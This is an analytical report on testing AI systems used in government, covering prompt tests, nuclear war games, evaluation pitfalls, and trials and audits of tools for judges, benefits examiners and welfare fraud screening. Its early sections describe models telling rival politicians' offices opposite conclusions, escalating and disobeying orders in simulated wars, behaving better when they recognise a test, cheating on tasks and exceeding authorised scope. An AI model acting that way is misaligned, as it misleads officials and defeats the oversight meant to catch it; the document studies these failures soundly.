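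AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, published *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* in April 2026, along with small tests of prompts that an official might write. In one test, a policy analyst asks a model for replies to two emails about AI regulation. In one email, the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, supports strong rules. In the other, the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor, worries about the burden on firms. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favours strong regulation and Merz's office that it favours caution, each time with "Medium" confidence.

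At least one of these assessments must be wrong. If "better supported" means more likely than not to be right, the model gave two opposing positions a combined probability of over 100%. An official who saw only one reply would have no way to notice the contradiction, because the facts cited in both replies could all be true.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also state opposite opinions, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from that of the opinion. A department could separate them by testing four versions of the email, pairing each name with each opinion, and running each version about 20 times to allow for inconsistency. The department should also decide beforehand what may vary. A briefing can reasonably use different arguments for different ministers, but its assessment of the evidence should be the same.

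In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power, changing only the stated source. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to an economics institute at ETH Zurich and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model explained that such a group would be unlikely to take this position. The question was about the argument, though some suspicion is reasonable because the attribution might be false. People often find an argument more persuasive when it comes from a source that would normally reject it. If an official pasted in a real but unexpected concession from a campaign group, the model might rate it lower because the group was an unlikely source.

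These examples do not show how often such changes affect the answer. AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that the chatbot sometimes pointed out that the request asked it to support a particular view. The tests do show that asking for an "evidence-based" answer is not a reliable safeguard, since both emails about AI regulation asked for one.

### Advice in simulated wars

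Researchers have tested models' advice on the highest-stakes decisions mainly through war games. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run simulated countries that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

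In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear powers and played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

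All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never gave way or withdrew. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of those that reached the threshold of tactical nuclear use.

In Payne's games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games and was willing to escalate suddenly, up to strategic nuclear war. An evaluator who ran only the games without a deadline would have judged it cautious.

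The sample is small. The published win rates imply that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. Three of the four open-ended games were against Claude, which won every open-ended game it played against other models. But against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one, and its recorded reasoning changed too.

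Playing a leader in a game is a different task from advising a real official. The models in Payne's games had a rival to beat and characters to play, including a risk-taking leader. In one scenario, the rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not come again. A refusal to back down may therefore show that the model was following its assigned role.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides direct evidence that the framing of a question affects how models respond. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the decision was presented as a move in a board game between two fictional countries. In this game only one side has nuclear weapons, and a launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so launching is always the best move.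 A model that recommends launching has solved the game correctly, but its answer is poor evidence of what it would advise a minister to do in a real conflict.

These tests are still relevant despite the objection, because defence staff use war games to explore how an opponent might react, and a model that helps with such a game is doing the same task as in the experiment. If it escalates more than real leaders would, staff could form a false idea of which threats work. The refusals also offer limited protection, since changing the framing was enough to get an answer.

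The results also change with details irrelevant to the merits of a strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, and that rewording a crisis prompt or running it again can change a model's decision. For a ministry, this instability is a stronger reason not to use models for such advice than any average level of aggression, because staff could correct for an adviser that is always too hawkish but not for one whose advice changes with the language used.

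*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* partly answers the objection. Its scenarios involve real countries and cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. It runs each scenario repeatedly, shuffles the order of the answers, and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Comparing the results can show how much a recommendation depends on presentation, but the model still has only the information in the scenario, and nobody acts on its answer.

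### From the test to the job

An agency uses test results to predict how a model will handle the agency's own files. If stated preferences work as goals, a model should do better work when the result is something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first measured each model's preferences with the method from *Utility Engineering*, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promises.

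| What differed between the two prompts | Share of decided pairs won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to make an effort, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, or no cause is named | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The other three rows show that the judges could detect differences in quality and that the models could vary it. The models' preferences were consistent, but offering a preferred outcome had little or no effect on how well they wrote. This is evidence against treating the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* as goals that a model will work towards.

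The evidence on advice is less reassuring. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they advised people to support and which requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A department should therefore worry more about a model's preferences when using it to draft recommendations than when using it to translate letters.

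For the last row of the table, the researchers excluded cases where the models refused to help a harmful cause, but the remaining texts were still worse than normal. If a department's lawful work superficially resembles something a model has learned to avoid, staff might therefore receive poorer drafts without the warning that a refusal would give.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reviews another study in which different models described their values in nearly identical terms, far more alike than people's descriptions, but their behaviour often didn't match what they had said. It also criticises some supposed tests of behaviour, including an earlier study that compared a general moral question with a more detailed version of the same dilemma. That study treated the second answer as revealed behaviour, although in both cases the model was only saying what it would do. An agency should ask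 a supplier whether a "behavioural" test recorded the model's actions or only its answers.

Tests that record actions have a different weakness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, and the improvement held in scenarios unlike those used in training. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the reduction may therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

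Suppose a model breaks rules in 0.4% of test cases, but recognises 80% of the cases as tests and breaks no rules in those. All its failures then come from the other 20%, where its failure rate is 2%. An agency whose cases never look like tests should therefore expect a failure rate of 2%, five times the published figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

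Cheating is a related problem, and it is why METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends so heavily on the scoring. Imagine 100 runs with 60 honest successes, 20 failures and 20 cases of cheating. The success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 75% if the evaluator drops those runs. The relevant figure for an agency is 60%, because a model that cheats by marking a case as complete has not assessed the claimant. Evaluators should also report the 20 cases of cheating separately, like the safety scores in the Princeton study.

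A developer's own tests can find a serious fault and lead it to stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This kind of failure has known consequences, since agents have also exceeded their authority outside tests. A failed test like this one deserves more weight than a passed one, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use, but recognising a test is much less likely to explain why it broke the rules.

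## Randomised trials with judges, caseworkers and examiners

An official who uses a learned system may correct its mistakes, copy them or ignore its good suggestions, so testing the system alone does not show how good the final decisions will be. Suppose an official and a system each judge whether claims qualify for a benefit. The official is right on 80% of claims, the system is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72% of claims, both are wrong on 2%, and they disagree on the other 26%. The share of correct final decisions can then range from 72%, if every disagreement is settled wrongly, to 98%, if every one is settled correctly. The low end is worse than the official working alone. Somebody has to test the officials and the system together to find out where in this range an office falls.

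Comparing officials who use a tool with officials who don't is a poor test of the tool, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. If keen officials decide 12 cases a day and the rest decide 10, and only the keen ones take up a new tool, its users will look 20% more productive even if the tool does nothing. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this by choosing at random who is offered the tool. They then normally compare everyone who was offered it, including those who never opened it, with everyone who wasn't, because if they left out the non-users, the groups would again differ in other ways.

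Random assignment does not remove every problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may use freely available AI tools, and that researchers may be tempted to redefine quality afterwards. It also recommends giving both groups the same screens, with the AI features switched off for the control group, because the effect of a better layout might otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

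### Judges in Pakistan

The largest of these trials took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches 129,235 court rulings and statutes and cites the passages it finds. The researchers recruited 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts and randomly divided them into three groups.

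| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute lectures on using JudgeGPT in court work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Judges used the tool much more when their training was targeted. Forty weeks after getting access to the same tool, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent over 200 prompts, while those with generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Targeted training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and to ask fewer open legal questions, where a chatbot is more likely to invent something and the answer takes longer to check.

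In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they often used generative AI, and targeted training raised this share by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever chatbots the judges could find for themselves, rather than with work done without AI.

The best-known result, that courts with JudgeGPT resolved more cases, rests on weaker evidence. Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the latest available figures ended in December 2024, before the control and generic-training groups started their courses in 2025. Mehmood and colleagues therefore could not compare the three groups. Instead, they tested whether case counts rose more in districts where a larger share of judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year,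 or 6.3% more than the average district.

A district's share depends partly on how many of its judges volunteered, which was not random. The districts looked similar beforehand, and their case counts showed little sign of diverging in earlier years. But courts where many judges volunteered could still have improved faster in 2024 for other reasons.

The estimate is also so large that it is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges caused a 6.3% rise across a whole district, and nobody else changed, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. Before the trial, its judges decided an average of 115 cases a month, so a 32% rise would mean more than eight extra cases a week. Yet over the first 40 weeks, judges with targeted training each sent only about five prompts a week. Some of the increase probably has another cause. The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every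 dollar spent depends on the same figure, so it is equally doubtful.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. The trial supports this claim for use of the tool but cannot support it for the number of cases resolved, because the judges with generic training did not yet have JudgeGPT in the year the case counts cover.

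Mehmood and colleagues measured the quality of decisions in two main ways. One was the rate of appeals within the district courts, which fell by less than 1% in a district with the median share. It may take years to learn how often the higher courts reverse the decisions.

For the other measure, a language model, GPT-5-mini, compared written opinions by the same judge from before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample without knowing which opinion was later. Their combined view matched the model's 70.6% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. On this evidence the model is a fair substitute for a lawyer, but lawyers themselves often disagree about which opinion is better.

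The comparison covered only 259 judges, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A GPT model may also favour text that another GPT model helped to write. The two measures make a collapse in quality unlikely, but neither shows whether the right party won. The researchers found no clear rise in biased language about women or religion.

In the chat records, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept, in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to do part of the judging, for example by assessing what the right decision was or writing the reasoning with little input from them. An agency that buys a tool to supply evidence may find that some of its staff use it for recommendations.

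### Unemployment claims in Colorado

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefit after leaving a job, an examiner may need to send further questions to the claimant or the former employer. A Stanford team built a tool that suggests topics to ask about and drafts the questions (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). They tested it with the state's labour department on 200 past claims. Eight examiners produced 788 drafts, using the tool in alternate weeks. Six senior and quality-assurance staff compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

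All eight examiners called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. The model's unedited drafts also compared well with the questions the department had sent when it first handled the claims.

| Drafts compared | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, or the original questions | 54% | 31% |
| Examiners without AI, or the original questions | 56% | 26% |

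The researchers found no significant difference in quality between drafts written with and without the tool. The second row of the table shows that examiners working without AI during the trial did at least as well against the original questions. The tool cut the average drafting time by 4 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero, and made the questionnaires slightly longer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3. An agency that saw only the examiners' opinions and the first row of the table would have had good reason to buy the tool.

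Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why even the trial drafts written without AI were better than the originals. The department had chosen the eight examiners, who may have been more skilled than average. They worked without a backlog and on a screen that showed all the relevant information together. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. In a before-and-after comparison, all of this improvement would have looked like an effect of the tool. Many government pilots introduce a new screen, extra attention from managers and a group of willing staff along with the AI, so their results could overstate its effect in the same way.

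Eight examiners are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Two of them said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Their drafts were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. The researchers suggest that the tool could make examiners more consistent, which would matter to claimants whose result depends on which examiner handles their file. This is promising, but the evidence comes from two people whom the researchers grouped together after the trial, based on what the two had said about the tool. A trial with newly hired examiners would be a better test.

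Because the claims were old, nobody sent the new questions to a claimant or an employer. The trial measured the quality of the questions, and it is still unknown whether better questions would lead to faster or more accurate benefit decisions.

### What happens when the chatbot is wrong

Unlike the researchers in Pakistan and Colorado, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues controlled when the system was right. Their study, *LLMs in social services* (2026), tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. These caseworkers give advice but do not decide claims.

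Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Some saw only the questions, and the rest also saw a chatbot's suggested answer. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance instead of using a live chatbot, so they could set how often the suggestions each caseworker saw were right.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
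|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% right | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% right | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% right | 51 | 76% |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because they were right more often than caseworkers working from memory. But wrong suggestions did harm. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, 38% of unaided answers were right. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. The harm was greatest on easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got 75% of these right, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up a right answer that they would have found on their own.

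These figures give a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right to improve accuracy. On the hardest questions, a right suggestion added about 45 points and a wrong one subtracted about 9, so the chatbot would help if it were right more than about one time in six. On easy questions, a right suggestion added only about 10 points, and the chatbot would have to be right more than four times in five. The second estimate is based on only four questions, but it suggests that an agency would do better to offer a chatbot for unfamiliar rules than for questions staff answer every day.

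The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They also followed suggestions at about the same rate whatever their quality, so they accepted many bad ones and rejected many good ones. Even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

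The experiment probably makes the chatbots look more useful than they would be at work. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. With a policy manual, caseworkers would probably beat the 49% baseline, though they might also catch more of the wrong suggestions. They also didn't have to work out what to type. In a separate check, a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that makes software for public services, answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76% of the same questions in open form.

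The claim that a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% also comes from this experiment. It appears in Nava's case study by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. The case study describes the same 125 caseworkers and shares authors with the paper on SNAP, so the two come from one project and do not independently confirm each other. The 40% is almost certainly a relative gain. Average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, which is 21 percentage points, or about 44% of the starting figure. A rise of 40 points would have taken average accuracy to 89%, well above the accuracy of even those caseworkers who saw the best suggestions.

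The 21-point average also depends on the mix of chatbots the researchers simulated. Of the caseworkers who saw suggestions, more than half saw ones that were 96% to 100% correct. Gosciak and colleagues estimate that Nava's real chatbot would have answered 76% to 82% of the same sets of questions correctly. That puts it between the least accurate simulated chatbots, which added 8 points, and the middle group, which added 24.

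Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations, which had a comparison group but no random assignment. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use fell over time, and the evidence on whether the chatbot eased caseworkers' burdens was inconclusive. A tool that improves answers in a test can still have little effect in an office if staff seldom use it.

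### Savings that staff report themselves

Governments more often ask staff to estimate how much time they have saved. In late 2024, 12 British public bodies gave 20,000 employees licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook (UK Government, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*). *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports the government's finding that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

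The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, published a more cautious assessment the following August, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary of each task for a week, and 32% sent one back. It subtracted time that people spent on output they did not use, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. Most kinds of task still showed small savings, with the largest for written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot.

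Although 72% of respondents were satisfied, the department found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either, though the evaluators interviewed only six of them. Staff could be satisfied without being more productive if they spent the minutes they saved checking the output or improving documents that were already good enough. The evaluation also did not measure the output of a comparison group, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

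The department could have run a randomised trial at little extra cost. It gave about 30% of its licences to staff picked at random, to make the users more representative. For a trial, it would also have had to track the work of staff who were in the same draw but did not get a licence.

Half of the examiners in the Colorado trial believed that the tool saved them time, but the measurements did not match their impression. People can also misjudge the quality of their work. Magesh and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI assistant led software engineers to write code with more security flaws and made them more confident that it had none.

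One of the few trials with policy officials will also rely mainly on self-reports. De Silva (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, plans to give 30 Sri Lankan officials a tool that searches policy documents and evaluation reports, and to compare them with 30 others. The main outcomes are answers to a questionnaire about attitudes and practice. With so few people, the trial can reliably detect only an effect of at least 0.73 standard deviations, which would put the average official with the tool above about 77% of the control group. A secondary outcome, how far the officials' policy documents use evidence, would be more useful to a government. The trial is due to end in January 2028.

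### Can reviewers catch the mistakes?

Automation bias can lead an official to accept a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The SNAP experiment is strong evidence of the first mistake. None of these trials tested for the second, which may matter more in systems that select cases for review, because staff have little reason to look at a case the system did not select.

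Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias in Colorado. Examiners used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. The edits show that examiners were paying attention, but the researchers planted no errors, so the study does not show whether examiners would have noticed a serious mistake. The drafts may also have been easier to check than the chatbot's answers about SNAP. An experienced examiner can judge a follow-up question by reading it, whereas a caseworker who has forgotten a SNAP rule cannot tell from a fluent answer whether the chatbot is right.

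Many laws and policies rely on a human reviewer to guard against a system's errors. In 2022 Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that they assume abilities that reviewers have not been shown to have. He also argued that human oversight can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets an agency blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. In his view, an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works.

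The SNAP results support the central part of this argument. When the suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate, caseworkers' answers were 76% accurate, at least 20 points lower than if they had accepted every suggestion. When the suggestions were poor, caseworkers accepted too many of the bad ones. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

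The same results also limit what follows from Green's argument. Caseworkers with suggestions did much better than those without, so a tool can be worth having even if its users are poor at spotting its errors. But an agency cannot assume that a weak system is safe because a person looks at the output. The experiment also does not show that agencies should remove the person, because its questions came with all the relevant facts and one agreed answer, while a real reviewer may know something about a claimant that the system does not.

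Supporters of human oversight can reply that reviewers do better with good training, and the Pakistan trial partly supports this. The targeted course taught judges to verify sources and avoid risky questions, and the judges did move towards safer uses. However, Mehmood and colleagues recorded what judges asked for and did not test whether they noticed false answers. The trial is good evidence that training can reduce how often staff face errors that are hard to spot, but it does not show whether training helps staff spot them.

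Evidence on better design is also incomplete. Gosciak and colleagues recommend showing the exact text of the policy beside each answer, and are studying whether this improves accuracy. They report that warnings about a chatbot's limits have had little proven effect and could make users distrust correct answers. Confidence scores, which some agencies use to route cases to reviewers, help less when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. DWP avoids part of the problem by not showing staff its fraud score.

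These trials all involve language models. Officials may respond differently to risk scores, because a number gives a reviewer less to check than a paragraph with citations. Trials with scores can also be very small. Magesh and colleagues mention an influential experiment on algorithm-assisted decisions that involved a single judge.

An agency can test its own reviewers by adapting the SNAP experiment's method. It would plant known wrong suggestions among the real ones, count how many its staff correct, and remove any they miss before a claimant is affected. It would also need to count how many right suggestions staff change for the worse. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the share they miss below about 10%, provided that the errors are typical and come from different cases. A one-off test would probably overstate how well reviewers do, since people take more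 care when they know they are being watched. Airports therefore insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray screens during ordinary shifts, and a benefits office could likewise plant a few errors every month without saying when.

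## Audits and pilots of systems in government use

An audit counts the errors in a known set of real cases. Because the cases come from ordinary work, the count includes the effects of rushed staff and incomplete files, which a trial can easily miss. But an audit usually has no control group, so it can give an error rate without showing what caused the errors.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a risk score that would replace the caseworker's first screening.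 Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations, without bias against vulnerable groups.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The software flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One enforcement officer would then check the flag, a second would investigate, and an official from another department would make the decision, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in a public register.

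Before relying on its welfare fraud model, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, the original model was biased against migrants and men. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

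| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. That share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, the share flagged was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. But among applicants the model flagged, the share wrongly flagged was higher for Dutch applicants.

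The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could therefore be wrongly flagged, which made the disparity look milder on the city's measure. Most ordinary applications need no investigation, so dividing the number of wrongly flagged applicants by all applicants or only by the blameless ones would give almost the same result.

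The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the register that the model could select applications for investigation better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

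The live pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, contradicted both claims. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, which flagged more people than caseworkers had. Investigators found problems in about the same share of those flagged. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

### Why the bias changed direction

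The model probably flagged too many people because its training cases differed from the live applications. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If a model is calibrated for a population in which half of the cases merit investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of cases merit it, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.1 to 1, or a probability of 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

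A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias reversed. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test, making a correction fitted to the old cases too strong for the new ones.

The choice of fairness measure cannot explain the reversal either, because the measure that reversed was the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. The choice did have other effects. After the reweighting, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong grew, as expected when fairness criteria conflict. Parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The team had adjusted only for nationality, and the city says it never checked whether applicants had children.

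Chance may account for some of the rest. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports compared results for eight ways of dividing the applicants, which makes it more likely that at least one gap arose by chance. The analysis reports no significance tests for the pilot.

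With a 10% rate for men, a pilot would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. At this pilot's pace, that would take a year or somewhat more. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. It had cost an estimated €535,000.

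The city's decision to return to caseworkers was sound on effectiveness alone, since the model sent more people to investigators and was no better at choosing them. The decision is harder to judge on bias, because the caseworkers' mistakes had fallen on the same two groups, women and Dutch nationals. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two processes on the same applications. It could have learned more if caseworkers had done the screening while the model scored the same applications in the background, with re-examinations that had no consequences, as in the first test.

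In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better results or a fairer score would not have answered this objection, because it was to using such a score at all.

### Survivors' benefits and a faulty set of rules

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. Since 2020, software has granted some claims for this benefit without human involvement. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies predefined rules. Any claim it does not grant goes to staff, so the software never refuses anyone.

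The software granted an estimated 8,100 claims between September 2023 and August 2024. From a sample of 160 decisions, the VA Office of Inspector General projected that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault (*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*, 2026).

| Fault | Decisions in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
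| Evidence not properly listed | 160 | 8,119 |
| Letter omitted findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The projection for evidence is solid despite the small sample. By the 3/*n* rule, if all 160 sampled decisions have a fault, likely fewer than 1.9% of the whole set, or about 150 decisions, are free of it. The estimate for wrong payments is much less certain, with a 90% interval from 124 to 713.

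The auditors therefore published cautious lower limits for payment errors, which affected at least 2% of decisions and totalled at least $2.7 million. Their best estimate of the total is $6.7 million. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the figure also includes underpayments. "Ruined" is also too strong, because the evidence supported most of the grants. The omissions still matter because findings in a claimant's favour normally bind VA in later decisions, and a survivor who never receives them may not know to rely on them.

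A lawyer told WHQR about one of the payment errors. The software granted the claim because the veteran's high blood pressure was officially connected to military service, but the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

This system followed fixed rules, so it is evidence about automation and oversight but not about machine learning. A faulty rule produces the same fault in every case it covers, which explains the uniform result of 160 out of 160. Because the fault repeats, a lawyer could have spotted the missing evidence by reading a single decision. An analyst reported it in April 2020, and VA staff closed the report that month without changing anything. Later quality checks missed it because their checklist covered whether the software had granted the right claims but left out most of what the law requires in the letters.

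VA's benefits agency replied that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, although its own quality staff had agreed with the auditors' findings. It also argued that checklists for manual claims are designed to catch variation between people, which rule-based software does not have. That is a good reason to check fewer automated decisions, but not to leave legal requirements off the checklist. The VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the checklist in July 2026, but its recommendation on legal compliance remains open.

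The auditors did not review comparable claims that staff had decided, so their results cannot show that the software did worse than people. Manual processing also produces errors. In a separate review, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that staff made at least one error in about 34% of cases about reducing a veteran's disability payments in 2024. Those cases are too different from the audited claims to compare directly.

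### More recorded errors at Veterans Affairs

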